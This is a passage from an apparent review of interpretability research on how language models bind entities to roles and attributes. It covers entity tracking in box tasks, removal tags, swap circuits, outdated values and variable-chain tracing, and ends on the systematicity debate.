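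At the person's own token, the probe scored 0.594, 0.644 and 0.601 on pairs it had not seen. These scores are low, but the maximum possible score was probably low too. The models read from left to right, so the vector at "doctor" is identical in "The doctor treated the lawyer" and "The doctor was treated by the lawyer". If the other constructions work the same way, a probe would score only about 0.75 even if the models encoded roles perfectly. The scores are also noisy because there were only three pairs of people. In Qwen, a probe limited to a random slice of the vector scored 0.713, higher than the probe that used the whole vector. These results are weak evidence that the models encode agency independently of who the agent is.

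In an earlier study, *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) compared sentence vectors in four older models, BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon. The vector for "The lawyer saved the author" was closer to the one for "The author saved the lawyer" than to the one for "The author was saved by the lawyer", but people judged the passive sentence more similar. Roles appear to have little effect on the overall similarity between vectors, but because that similarity reflects everything a vector encodes, a small component for roles could still determine a model's answers about who did what. In BERT, the only model where they could run the test, they also found attention heads that distinguish the roles regardless of syntax.

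Two further studies use linear methods to find slots. *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (2026) reports decoding directed relations, such as who is whose father, from texts that state them in random order. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, treated subject, verb and object as role vectors and explained over 60 per cent of the variation in three language models, but all their sentences had the same form.

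### Comparison with discourse referents

Linguists have a formal account of how a text keeps track of its entities. Discourse representation theory, which Hans Kamp developed in the early 1980s, represents a text as a set of discourse referents and a set of conditions on them. Referents are variables that stand for the things the text has introduced. For the table and the brush, the representation would be

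[x, y: table(x), brush(y), manufactured_in(x, Australia), designed_in(x, Italy), manufactured_in(y, China), designed_in(y, France)].

An entity index resembles a discourse referent. Both come into use when the text first mentions an entity and collect what the text later states about it. A relation index corresponds less closely to a predicate such as designed_in, because the predicate is the same symbol in every text, while the index depends on the order of mention. Designing would become relation 1 if the text mentioned it before manufacture.

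The theory also has conditions with no counterpart in the grid. *Specifying Logic Programs in Controlled Natural Language* defines conditions that state that two referents are the same, and others that combine conditions by negation, implication or disjunction. A predicate can take any number of referents, but a grid cell joins one entity to one attribute, so it can't represent all three participants in "Alice gives Bob a book". "Every child misbehaves occasionally" introduces a variable that stands for no particular child, and the theory places it in a nested box that acts as a quantifier. Models may handle such sentences by other means, but the grid experiments didn't include any.

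### Repeated people, nested facts and new contexts

In "Alice loves Bob. Bob loves Carol.", Bob is loved in one fact and loves in the other. The experiments on slots don't use such texts. Zhou's three facts involve six different people, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues drew the items for each position in a group from a separate set. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui describe how a model assigns indices when an entity becomes an attribute as an open problem. The two mentions of Bob have separate vectors, so a model could give each its own role without linking them. Some models can also hold two bindings at the same token, since Bogdan and Lindsey found that one token can carry information about both the current entity and the previous one.

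Models also have trouble when roles change in stored knowledge, and often can't produce a fact in one direction if they learned it in the other during training. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) traces this failure, known as the reversal curse, to difficulty binding scattered information into unified concepts.

Facts can also be nested. In "Carol thinks that Alice loves Bob", one slot of "thinks" contains a whole fact with slots of its own. A fact address and a slot might be enough to find "Bob", but they would not record that the inner fact is Carol's belief and may be false. The lookback experiments used stories about beliefs, but each belief was only about what a container held.

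It is also unclear whether a slot stays the same across different kinds of text. Zhou's slot changes worked on new names, but the new texts were lists of the same form. For fact addresses, Zhou also tested short paragraphs with varied verbs. Vectors estimated on lists selected the intended fact in 44.5 per cent of cases in Qwen, 42.4 in Gemma and 14.0 in Llama, compared with 80.5, 52.2 and 29.3 on matching lists. A similar test of slots could apply the change estimated on "Alice loves Bob" to "Bob is loved by Alice", where the expected answer depends on whether the slot encodes the lover or the first name.

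## Changing a binding: putting in, moving and removing

The experiments on internal tags and order indices used texts that state each fact once, so they don't test the fourth requirement, reassignment, in which later text changes a binding. Most research on reassignment uses a task that Kim and Schuster (2023) introduced in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*. The lists of seven boxes in earlier sections are a simplified version of this task in which nothing moves.

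### The box task

Kim and Schuster designed their task after finding a flaw in earlier evidence. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) had trained a probe on texts about seven beakers of coloured liquid, and it recovered the right state for about 75 per cent of the beakers after a series of pourings and drainings. But nearly 63 per cent of those beakers still held their original contents. Many others were empty, often because the text had just said to drain them. Only 12.4 per cent of cases required combining the starting state with later changes, and in those the probe was right 3.1 per cent of the time.

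A text in the box task describes what is in seven boxes, with at most three objects in each, and then lists up to twelve operations that put objects in, take them out or move them. The model has to complete a sentence such as "Box 2 contains". A program chooses the operations at random from those possible at that point, so it never takes an object out of a box that doesn't hold it. Kim and Schuster counted an answer as correct only if it named everything in the box, and reported accuracy by the number of operations that had affected that box.

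GPT-3 and Flan-T5 mostly repeated the starting contents. OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which was trained on code as well as text, still listed a box's full contents correctly in more than a quarter of cases after seven operations on it. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) extended the comparison to open models.

Larger models can now track simple changes of location. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, wrote short stories in which characters carry up to four objects between locations, and asked where one object ended up. Human readers had 40 seconds per story, and their accuracy fell from 87 per cent with one stationary object to 65 per cent with three moving ones. Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, with about 70 billion parameters, were almost always right, but these scores don't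 show how the models track the objects.

### No running inventory

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models update a representation of all seven boxes after every sentence, as a reader might. The experiments mainly use CodeLlama-13B, a Meta model with extra training on code, and Llama-3.1-70B.

Tang and colleagues recorded the vector at the last word of the unfinished sentence "Box 1 contains the" and trained two sets of linear probes on it. Global probes predicted which of the seven boxes each of 100 possible objects was in, or "nowhere". Local probes predicted only whether each object was in the box named in the sentence. They scored the probes only on objects that the text mentions, since "nowhere" is an easy guess for the others.

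In CodeLlama, the global probes scored below 0.3 at every layer, with chance at about 0.12. The local probes reached nearly 0.9, with chance at 0.5. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern. The global and local scores aren't directly comparable, because choosing among eight options is harder than answering yes or no. Still, if the vector held a full inventory, the global probes should have scored much higher than 0.3.

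The model could instead spread the inventory over the text, with each operation sentence holding the new contents of the box it affects. Tang and colleagues tested this with probes at the box number in each operation sentence. In CodeLlama, these probes detected only 29 per cent of the objects in the box at that point in the text, and only 13 per cent of their positive predictions were right. At the last word of the question, the figures were 63 and 57 per cent.

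The researchers found no evidence that the model works through the operations in order, one layer after another, once it reaches the question. If it did, a box's earlier contents should be readable at earlier layers than its final contents. No such sequence appeared, even when the researchers kept only the texts that the model had answered correctly. They concluded that the model collects the relevant sentences in parallel when the question makes clear which box matters.

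*The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) gives a reason to expect this. Each layer computes from the layers below it, so if the state after one sentence depends on the state after the previous one, the later state has to sit at a higher layer, and a long text eventually uses up all the layers. This can't be the whole explanation for twelve operations, because the paper also cites a proof that the number of layers needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of changes.

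Models do keep a running state in at least one other setting. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) gave ordinary language models long sequences from hidden Markov models, random processes whose next symbol depends on a state that an observer can't see. An ideal observer would keep a probability for each hidden state and update it after every symbol. Linear probes recovered these probabilities from the models' vectors. The difference may arise because every symbol in such a sequence depends on the current state, whereas nothing in a box text depends on the contents of Box 1 until the question about them.

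Tang and colleagues probed the models without giving them worked examples, and both models do poorly in that setting. Llama-3.1-70B gave the exact contents of a box in 29 per cent of cases after one operation, partly because it seldom identified a box as empty. With two worked examples, it reached 91 per cent. The probes may therefore understate what the model represents when it does the task well.

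### Putting in and taking out

"Put the watch into Box 1" adds a second object to a box that already holds, say, a peach. Tang and colleagues found that the model retrieves both by order of mention, through the four groups of attention heads that Prakash and colleagues had traced for texts without changes. Partly different heads read the starting list and the "put" sentence, but both sets pass on the object's place in that order in the same form. The researchers found the directions that carry the place of a starting object. Patching only those directions between two texts redirected the model's answer just as well for newly added objects as for starting ones. Directions found from added objects also worked for starting ones.

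However, CodeLlama rarely used both bindings in one answer. After one "put" operation, the first object it named was correct in 91 per cent of texts, but it gave the full contents in only about 19 per cent. It usually listed either the starting objects or the new one.

Removal is harder to study because its effect is a word missing from the model's answer. Tang and colleagues compared the score the model gives each object with and without a removal sentence in the text. Adding the sentence raised the scores of most objects, but it raised the removed object's score least, so that object fell in the ranking. The object also fell, though by less, when the removal concerned a different box from the one in the question. Most of the other models they tried behaved the same way, including some that were not trained on code.

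They next trained 700 classifiers, one for each pair of an object and a box, to predict whether the object had never been in the box, was in it now, or had left it. In a sentence such as "Remove the jar from Box 2", the classifiers worked well at both "jar" and "2", so the model had information about which object had been removed from which box.

To test whether the model uses this information, the researchers deleted the part of the vector that the classifiers read, at one layer and one word at a time. Deleting it at "jar" brought the jar back into the answer, while deleting it at "2" changed nothing. In "put" sentences, deleting it at the box number made the model leave out the new object. So a "put" operation binds an object to a box, but a "remove" operation marks the object itself. Tang and colleagues call this mark a remove tag, and its effect global removal, because the tag lowers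 the object's chances whichever box the question is about.

The researchers treat a move as a combination of removing and putting in. "Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1" puts a remove tag on the apple and binds the apple to Box 1. A global tag alone would also suppress the apple in Box 1, so the new binding must be strong enough to overcome the tag.

### Three tests of global removal

Global removal gives right answers in the original box task because of how Kim and Schuster's program builds the texts. No two boxes hold the same object, so removing an object from its box removes it from the whole scene. Every removal names the box that holds the object, and no object comes back after its removal. A model can therefore ignore the box in "Remove the jar from Box 2" and still answer correctly.

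Tang and colleagues wrote 300 texts for each of three situations in which ignoring the box or the order of operations does matter. In the first, the model is told to remove an object from a box that doesn't contain it, and is then asked about the box that does. In the second, two boxes hold the same kind of object, and one of the objects is removed. In the third, an object is removed and then put back in a box.

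In the worked case, the text says that there is a pill in Box 0, a jar and a pill in Box 3 and a map in Box 4, and then continues "Remove the pill from Box 0. Box 3 contains the". The right answer is the jar and the pill, because only the pill in Box 0 was removed. A model that recorded the removal for the pair of pill and Box 0 would get this right, because the pair of pill and Box 3 would be unchanged. On the global account, the model tags the word "pill" in the removal sentence. It then collects the objects that belong to Box 3, the jar and the pill, but the tag lowers the score for "pill", so the model names only the jar.

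CodeLlama dropped the object in this way in 56 per cent of such texts and Llama-3.1-70B in 27 per cent. The researchers then tried to repair these failures by deleting the tag from the vector at "pill" in the removal sentence, without changing the text. The missing object returned to the answer in 73 per cent of CodeLlama's failures and 74 per cent of Llama's.

| Situation | CodeLlama-13B: object wrongly missing (%) | Llama-3.1-70B: object wrongly missing (%) | CodeLlama-13B: failures repaired (%) | Llama-3.1-70B: failures repaired (%) |
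|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from the wrong box | 84 | 49 | 66 | 59 |
| Same object in two boxes | 56 | 27 | 73 | 74 |
| Removed object put back | 62 | 1 | 24 | 50 |

The repair rates are for the single layer that worked best. They matter because CodeLlama often leaves out an object even when the text removes nothing, so the failure rates alone could partly reflect incomplete lists. Deleting the tag brings the object back, which shows that the tag caused many of the omissions.

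The texts that remove an object from the wrong box have high failure rates, but they are the least clear test. If a text says that the hat is in Box 3 and then says to remove it from Box 0, a reader could reasonably suppose that the writer meant Box 3. The example with the two pills doesn't have this ambiguity.

When the text put an object back, deleting the tag did little to help CodeLlama. Tang and colleagues suggest that the model also has to recognise that the "put" came after the removal, and deleting the tag doesn't provide that information. Llama-3.1-70B almost never failed on these cases, so a later "put" must outweigh the tag in the larger model. Deleting the tag repaired 50 per cent of its failures, but there were only a handful.

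### Swapping the contents of two boxes

Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking in large language models*, studied a change that does take the boxes into account. In a typical text, Box R holds a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The contents of R and S are then swapped, and the model has to say what R contains. They tested four instruction-tuned models, two Gemma and two Llama, with 3 to 12 billion parameters.

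A model could rewrite the pairings as soon as it reads the swap, so that R goes with the sock from then on. Or it could leave the original pairings alone and apply the swap only when looking up the answer. In that case the swap acts as a function ρ on the places in the original list:

ρ(1) = 2, ρ(2) = 1, ρ(3) = 3.

For the question about R, the function maps place 1 to place 2, and the model retrieves the object at place 2 in the original list, the sock.

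The patching results supported the lookup account. Information about the boxes reached the end of the text through the swap sentence and the question, but information about the sock went there directly from its first mention. If the model had rewritten the pairings, information about the sock should have passed through a later mention of a box. Oh and Demberg also patched the vector at the full stop after the swap. This affected only questions about one box, while patching at the end of the question had a stronger effect on questions about all three boxes. The model therefore seems to store an instruction about the boxes at the swap sentence and carry it out at the question.

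They then searched for the attention heads responsible. Heads in the middle layers carry the place of the other box from the swap sentence to the question, and heads at the last token use it as a pointer to the object. The models kept much of their accuracy with every other head averaged out.

| Model | Heads kept | Accuracy with these heads | Accuracy of the full model | Accuracy with random heads |
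|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 38 of 672 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.34 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83 of 768 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 42 of 672 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40 of 1,024 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.38 |

Oh and Demberg tested the pointer in Gemma 2 9B by copying only the attention pattern of one group of heads from another text, in which the answer was the first object in the list. This raised the score of the rabbit, the first object in the main text, by 6.79. In a control where the other text differed only in its objects, copying the pattern raised the score of that text's answer by only 0.26. The heads therefore carried a position in the list rather than an object.

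They also shifted the binding ID in the queries or the keys of these heads, much as Feng and Steinhardt had swapped tags. In Gemma 2 9B, either shift alone sent attention to the wrong object, but the two together nearly cancelled out. In the two Llama models they did not cancel out, so the heads there seem to rely mainly on the keys. The effects in Gemma 3 12B were small.

These results are consistent with those of Tang and colleagues, as Oh and Demberg point out. Both studies found that the model leaves the original facts in place and works out the change when it reads the question, so a circuit that updates a binding is compatible with a model that keeps no running state. However, swaps affect the right boxes, while removals also affect boxes not mentioned in the removal.

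The wording of the two operations may explain this. A removal sentence names the object, and in ordinary texts a tag on that word is enough for a correct answer. A swap sentence names only boxes, so there is no object word to tag and the model has to use the boxes to find the answer. If so, the model should handle swaps correctly even when two boxes hold the same kind of object. Kim and Schuster's harder version of the task would also test this, because it includes instructions to move the whole contents of one box to another without naming the objects.

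Other differences between the studies make a direct comparison uncertain. Oh and Demberg used a single swap among three boxes, or five boxes with an extra, irrelevant swap, and three of their four models solved the task almost perfectly. Tang and colleagues used up to twelve operations, and their models often failed. But Tang and colleagues found signs of global removal in Gemma 2 9B, and Oh and Demberg found the swap circuit in its instruction-tuned version, so one model can probably have both mechanisms.

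### Old values that stay in the text

Each token in a transformer can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the model can't overwrite the vector at "Thailand" when the text later moves Bob to Peru. It has to use the later record when it answers. This can still count as variable binding, because a database that only adds entries and always reads the newest one also lets a variable change its value. We can test for it by measuring how reliably the model uses the newest record.

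In *Lost with a Map*, Dokme and Heck (2026) examined eight models on dialogues in which a user asks for something and then changes a detail. Probes could still read the old value at its original mention in 87 to 90 per cent of 304 such changes, where chance is 50 per cent. Dokme and Heck also blocked attention to a value's only mention in matched dialogues and measured how far the score for that value fell relative to its rival. The average fall was 14.66 when the value was still current and 6.31 when the user had replaced it, so the old value still influenced the models, but less than a current one.

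In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) reassigned one variable many times among unrelated lines and asked for its current value. Qwen2.5-7B made 333 errors, 331 of which were earlier values of the same variable. In those cases, the model had kept the variable separate from the others but gave an outdated value.

Guo and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which attention directly copies one value, with a probability equal to its attention weight. Suppose the current value always scores 1 higher than each old value. With one old value, the model copies the current value 73 per cent of the time, but with eight it does so only 25 per cent of the time, although the scores are the same. More updates can therefore cause more errors without any loss of information. Consistent with this, a probe at the last token gave the current value an average probability above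 80 per cent even when Qwen and Llama models answered with an old value.

The researchers then raised the attention scores of the current value and lowered those of the old ones, without retraining. Accuracy rose from 42 to 89 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B and from 5 to 81 per cent in Mistral-7B. It barely changed in Qwen2.5-14B, where they used a cruder version with a fixed adjustment. A separate program identified the current value, so the experiment shows where the models go wrong but doesn't give them a way to find that value themselves.

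Guo and colleagues also gave two much stronger models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, records of 2,048 operations in which parcels pass between 16 slots. Each handoff depends on what earlier ones left in the slots, so finding the latest mention of a slot isn't enough. The models could reason in writing before answering. GPT-5.6 Sol got 9 of 40 questions right, and Claude Opus 4.8 got 18 right and ran out of space on nine others. Both models answered all 40 correctly when given the final contents of the slots instead of the history.

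## Following chains of variables in short programs

Finding out where Bob lives takes one lookup, from his name to a country. In a computer program, a variable's value may be another variable, so finding a number can mean following a chain of names. Programmers call this indirection. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a small transformer from scratch to follow such chains and examined it at many points during training to see how the mechanism formed.

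### The programs

Each program has sixteen assignments and ends with a query for the value of one variable. The variables are single lower-case letters and the values are digits. This shortened example has six assignments.

```
1  c = 7
2  f = c
3  k = 2
4  j = k
5  b = j
6  w = j
7  #w:
```

The last line queries w. Line 6 sets w to j, line 4 sets j to k, and line 3 sets k to 2, so the answer is 2, reached in three steps, or "hops." The other lines are distractors. Lines 1 and 2 form a separate chain that ends in 7, and line 5 branches off the correct chain.

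A generator wrote 500,000 programs with chains of one to four hops in equal numbers. The first line of each program always assigns a digit. On each later line, the generator put a digit on the right-hand side 30 per cent of the time and an earlier variable otherwise. In trials with simpler programs, models had learned shortcuts, such as answering with the number from the longest chain. Wu and colleagues therefore made the generator favour extending chains that were already long, so that each program would contain several long chains.

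The model has 12 layers with 8 attention heads each, and 37.8 million weights. It treats every character as a token and was trained only on these programs.

### Three phases of learning

For the first 800 training steps, the model answered correctly about 12 per cent of the time. It had learned that the answer is a digit, but not which one.

Accuracy then jumped to 56 per cent and stayed there until about step 14,000. In this phase the model relied on two rules. One was to give the number on line 1, and the other was to give the number on line 2 if that line had one. It was right more than 90 per cent of the time when the answer was on line 1 and about 65 per cent when it was on line 2. In the example, the first rule gives 7, which is wrong. The rules often work because the generator favours long chains, which have to start early in the program. Accuracy on one-hop programs improved more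 slowly, since their answer can be on any line.

The model's accuracy then rose sharply a second time, to over 99.9 per cent on programs it had not seen, regardless of the chain's length or the answer's position. Five more training runs from different random starting weights went through the same three phases.

### How the number travels

To trace the finished mechanism, Wu and colleagues made a second version of each program that differed only in the number at the end of the chain. In the example, line 3 would become "k = 9". If patching a vector from the changed program into the original made the model answer 9, that vector carried the number.

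When the answer was not on an early line, the vectors that mattered were on the right-hand side of each line in the chain, in turn. For the example, the path is roughly as follows.

| Token | Layers at which its vector carries the number |
|---|---|
| "2" in k = 2 | 6 |
| "k" in j = k | 7–8 |
| "j" in w = j | 8–9 |
| "w" in the last line | 10 |
| The final colon | After layer 11 |

The model works forwards, copying the 2 to line 4 and then to line 6, whereas a person would probably start at w and work backwards.

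Replacing the outputs of individual attention heads showed which ones carry the number along the chain. Two heads, in layers 6 and 7, handle the first hop, and the one in layer 6 matters more. Three heads in layers 7, 8 and 9 handle the second and third hops, and three in layer 11 move the number to the final colon. The head in layer 8 takes part in both the second and third hops, which suggests that the model represents the number and the names similarly at each step and doesn't use a separate mechanism for every depth.

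In four-hop programs, patching had no effect after the second line of the chain, although the model answers these programs correctly. The number must reach the end by a route that this method missed, perhaps as copies at several tokens.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether the model keeps a table of all the variables as it reads. They trained linear probes on the vector at the end of each line to predict the current value of all 26 letters. At the best layer, the probes predicted 30.87 per cent of the assigned variables correctly and got the complete table right 8.90 per cent of the time. Wu and colleagues concluded that the model tracks only the bindings it needs for the answer.

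That conclusion goes too far, because attention only reads earlier tokens. The vectors on line 4 are the same whichever variable the last line queries, so they can't depend on which bindings the answer will need. The model more likely computes the value of the variable assigned on each line, including b on line 5, and stores it on that line. The probes would fail in that case too, because no single vector would hold the whole table. The box experiments of Tang and colleagues also found no running table, but the models there seemed to leave the computation until the question, while this model does most of it earlier.

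### The early-line rule that stays

The patching results looked different for programs whose answer is on line 1. With chains of two to four hops, the number went from line 1 to the final colon in layer 1 without passing through the chain. One-hop programs seemed to use both this direct route and the chain.

Wu and colleagues repeated the test on copies of the model saved during training. Patching the colon after this early layer switched the answer in over 80 per cent of line-1 programs from the second phase to the end of training. The line-2 rule mattered only early in training. So the model kept the line-1 rule and built on top of it the tracing mechanism, which overrides the rule when the answer is elsewhere.

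Networks often drop such rules. According to *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), most one-layer transformers trained on a different task relied on the first symbol for a time, but the rule did not last in models trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. In *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026), models developed a strong shortcut early, and a general circuit displaced it in those that went on to generalise. Wu and colleagues also used weight decay, though only a little.

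The line-1 rule doesn't reduce this model's accuracy on the programs it trained on, because it can serve as a default that the tracing mechanism corrects. But Wu and colleagues also tested programs of 2 to 25 lines. When the answer was on line 2 or later, accuracy stayed high at all lengths. When it was on line 1, accuracy fell sharply for programs shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17. This is probably because every training program had the same length, so the first number always came exactly 64 tokens before the final colon, and an attention head could find it by distance alone. That would fit *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025), which found that the variety of distances in the training data affects whether a transformer learns a positional shortcut or a general mechanism.

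### The residual stream as memory

Wu and colleagues describe the residual stream as an addressable memory, the kind of read/write store that Gallistel and King said a mind must have. In their account, each assignment line is a storage location, with the variable on the left of the equals sign as its address and the number as its contents. An attention head reads by matching a name to an address, and writes by adding what it finds to the vector at a later token.

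In line 4 of the example, "j = k", the vector at "k" would have to hold several things at once. It starts with k, the name to look up, and needs j, the address later lines will use to find this one. After the first hop, it also contains 2.

Wu and colleagues tested whether names and numbers are stored separately. They looked for the components that best predicted each in the vectors that enter layer 6 at the right-hand side of each line. They left out programs that the line-1 rule could solve. Ten components predicted the number and 26 predicted the name on the left, matching the numbers of digits and letters. Swapping only the number components between two programs had the predicted effect on the answer in 92.17 per cent of cases. Swapping only the name components changed which variable the model looked up in 87.08 per cent.

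These swaps are good evidence of causal use and of role-filler independence, since either part can change while the other stays the same. They are weaker evidence that heads find a line by matching names. Oh and Demberg edited the heads' queries and keys for swapped boxes, but Wu and colleagues did not, so the matching step is an inference from where the number goes.

### Longer chains, new names and reassigned variables

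The model trained on at most four hops, but Wu and colleagues tested it on up to thirteen. Accuracy stayed high as long as the answer was not on an early line. This is surprising because, in the trace, the number moves about one line per layer between layers 6 and 10. That leaves room for roughly four hops, and at the same rate even all 12 layers would be too few for thirteen.

A transformer can in principle follow a chain using fewer layers than there are links. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) proves that, in a closely related task, a transformer can follow k links with ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers, or five layers for thirteen links. Its method doubles the distance covered at each layer. The transformer first connects each line to the line it points to, then uses that line's own pointer to jump two links, then four. But *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in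 Context?* (2025) calls a scheme of this kind hypothetical and observed a different one in its experiments, and *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) found that its models looked up one link after another through the layers.

The model might also have used a shortcut on the longer chains. If the test programs had sixteen assignments, a thirteen-hop chain would use all but three of them, so its number would have to be on one of the first four lines and would usually be the last number in the program. A model could get most of these programs right by picking the last number, without following the chain. Wu and colleagues report only accuracy for the longer chains, so their result doesn't show that the model has learned to follow chains of arbitrary length.

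One training run left out a tenth of the possible pairings of a letter with a digit. For example, the model might never see "k = 2" but would still see k and 2 in other lines. It did as well on the missing pairings as the original model did. This is the generality that Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for, at least across combinations. The paper doesn't report Marcus's stricter test, which would use an unfamiliar variable name. For this model, such a name would be a token whose starting vector was never adjusted in training.

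The programs printed in the paper assign each variable only once, and the paper reports no test in which a value changes. Suppose a program read "k = 2", "j = k", "k = 5". In Python, which the programs' syntax is based on, j would still be 2, because "j = k" copies k's value at that moment. The traced mechanism should get this right, since the second line can attend only to what came before it. A question about k is harder because the model can't overwrite the first line. Two lines now have the address k, and the model would have to prefer the later one, which its training did not teach it to do.

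Transformers can, in principle, track variables whose values change. *Latest Exact Match Attention* (2026) constructs a transformer that simulates a computer with registers and memory cells. The transformer writes each change as a new record and reads a cell by looking up the latest record with that address. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) trained 275-million-parameter transformers on sequences of 8 to 256 assignments. They learned to track both write-once variables and variables that later lines set to a new number, but they became unreliable on sequences much longer than those in training. When the sequences also swapped the values of two variables, the transformers did not fully learn the task even at the training lengths.

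### From one task to language models

Wu and colleagues show that a transformer can learn to follow references between variables without any part built for the purpose. This counts against the view that this ability requires a designed symbol system. But their model solved only one kind of problem, in one fixed format, and after the second phase it could reduce its errors only by learning to trace chains. A language model learns from text of every kind, and it can often answer by order of mention or by matching words, as the lists of people and countries showed.

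In the same state-tracking benchmark, the strongest language models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, did well on simple variables, whether written once or reassigned. They fell to chance on swaps, and on updates that depend on a variable's old value, once the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. These scores don't show how the models find a variable's value.

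Zhao and Du (2026), in *Syntax vs. Semantics*, looked inside open models for something like the mechanism in the small transformer. They gave Pythia-1.4B chains such as "a = 42; b = a;" at three points in its training. Attention from each variable to the one before it in the chain formed late and remained shallow, whereas for chains in ordinary English ("The Alpha is the Bravo") it was present throughout. To test whether models use this kind of attention, they switched off the eight heads that attended most strongly from a variable to its definition in two larger models, then asked the models to fill in a missing variable name in real Python code. Accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.335 to 0.265, compared with 0.295 when eight random heads were switched off. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a model specialised for code, it fell only from 0.890 to 0.853, so either other heads can perform the same function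 or the model can often infer the name from the surrounding code.

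## Whether binding comes from the architecture or from the training data

The small transformer that learned to trace variables through programs relied on shortcuts first, and nothing in its design ensured that it would get beyond them. Fodor and Pylyshyn would have seen this as the weak point of any network theory of the mind. They held that a connectionist who declares all minds to be systematic networks must also name the mechanism that makes them systematic, and the only one they knew of was a Classical architecture.

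### What a guarantee would require

Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, illustrate the systematicity challenge with a tiny language with only four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A mind could store these as a list of four unrelated items, which is probably the most efficient method for so small a language, and its behaviour would be perfectly systematic. But if every mind that speaks the language has all four sentences, the list doesn't explain why none has only three. A grammar that can put a or b on either side of R does explain this, because anyone who can build one of the sentences can build the others.

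Symbol systems can also fail to be systematic. A grammar could allow only a to come first, so that aRb is a sentence and bRa isn't. Goodale and Mascarenhas reply that this grammar is more complicated than the ordinary one and needs a special justification. In their view, symbol systems are systematic by default, but something has to make networks systematic.

Fodor and McLaughlin had made a stronger claim in 1990. They held that it is a law of nature that anyone who can think aRb can think bRa, and that a Classical architecture makes it impossible to have one ability without the other. They granted that Smolensky could wire a network to represent aRb if and only if it represents bRa, but argued that he could just as easily wire one to represent aRb if and only if it represents something unrelated.

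Hadley (1996), in *Connectionism, Systematicity, and Nomic Necessity*, argued that a Classical system needs procedures for rearranging the symbols a, R and b, and that having the symbols doesn't guarantee that a brain has those procedures. Natural selection may have supplied them, but it could equally have supplied suitable connection weights. Once either is in place, systematic behaviour follows with the same necessity. *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) discusses a related objection by the philosopher David Chalmers. The features that Fodor and Pylyshyn blamed for the failure of networks are also present in networks that implement a symbol system, and everyone agrees that those networks can be systematic.

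Hadley's reply counters the claim that symbols alone guarantee systematicity, but connectionists must still explain why a network's weights would end up in a systematic arrangement when so many others are possible. Learning is the obvious candidate for an explanation.

### Systematicity as something learned

The premise that thought is systematic is weakest for young children. Hadley cited evidence that they are only partly systematic early in learning a language. Russin and colleagues add that the ability to combine rules improves as children grow. If people acquire systematicity through experience, a theory of the mind doesn't need to build it in from the start.

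Systematic training data isn't enough by itself, however. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) reports that newer network designs still failed to generalise systematically after training on perfectly systematic data. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni got better results in 2023 with meta-learning, in which a network trains on many small learning problems and so learns how to learn. Each problem was a miniature language in which some made-up words stood for coloured discs and others for operations, such as repeating the previous disc three times. One disc word appeared only by itself, and the network then had to combine it with an operation.

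Goodale and Mascarenhas tested this network further and found that it struggled with rules that differed even slightly from those in its training, and that it made unsystematic errors on many problems of the kind it had trained on. Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, likewise concluded that meta-learning succeeds only under a very narrow definition of the set-up. The people in Lake and Baroni's study had no such training, though Lake and Baroni's defenders can point out that those people brought a lifetime of practice with language and didn't behave like ideal symbol systems either.

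Russin and colleagues suggest that language models get similar practice from ordinary text. Predicting the next word sometimes requires a model to learn a new word or rule from the preceding sentences and combine it with others. This would explain how a model could learn to handle arbitrary items without any part designed for it, but it doesn't show that a model's internal vectors contain anything like a symbol.

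### Symbols for places in a pattern

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for such symbols in Llama3-70B. They used the kind of pattern that Marcus and colleagues had tested on seven-month-old infants in 1999 to argue that people process symbols. In an invented example, the text reads "cup river cup", "lamp stone lamp", then "bread cloud". The rule is ABA, so the next word should be "bread". With "cup river river" and "lamp stone stone", the rule would be ABB and the next word "cloud". The words are random, so the model can rely only on which of them are the same. Llama3-70B answered 95 per cent of these questions correctly.

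Yang and colleagues propose that three groups of attention heads do this in sequence. The first group, which they call symbol abstraction heads, is in the early layers and acts at the third word of each complete example. In "lamp stone lamp", these heads attend from the second "lamp" to the first and copy the matching word's position within the example, but little of the information that identifies the word. The vector at the second "lamp" then in effect represents the symbol A. In "lamp stone stone", the vector at the third word would represent B.

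The next group, the symbolic induction heads in the middle layers, continues the pattern. An ordinary induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts whatever followed it. Symbolic induction heads do something similar with the marks. At the end of the text, they attend to the third word of each complete example. Both words are marked A, so the heads predict that A comes next.

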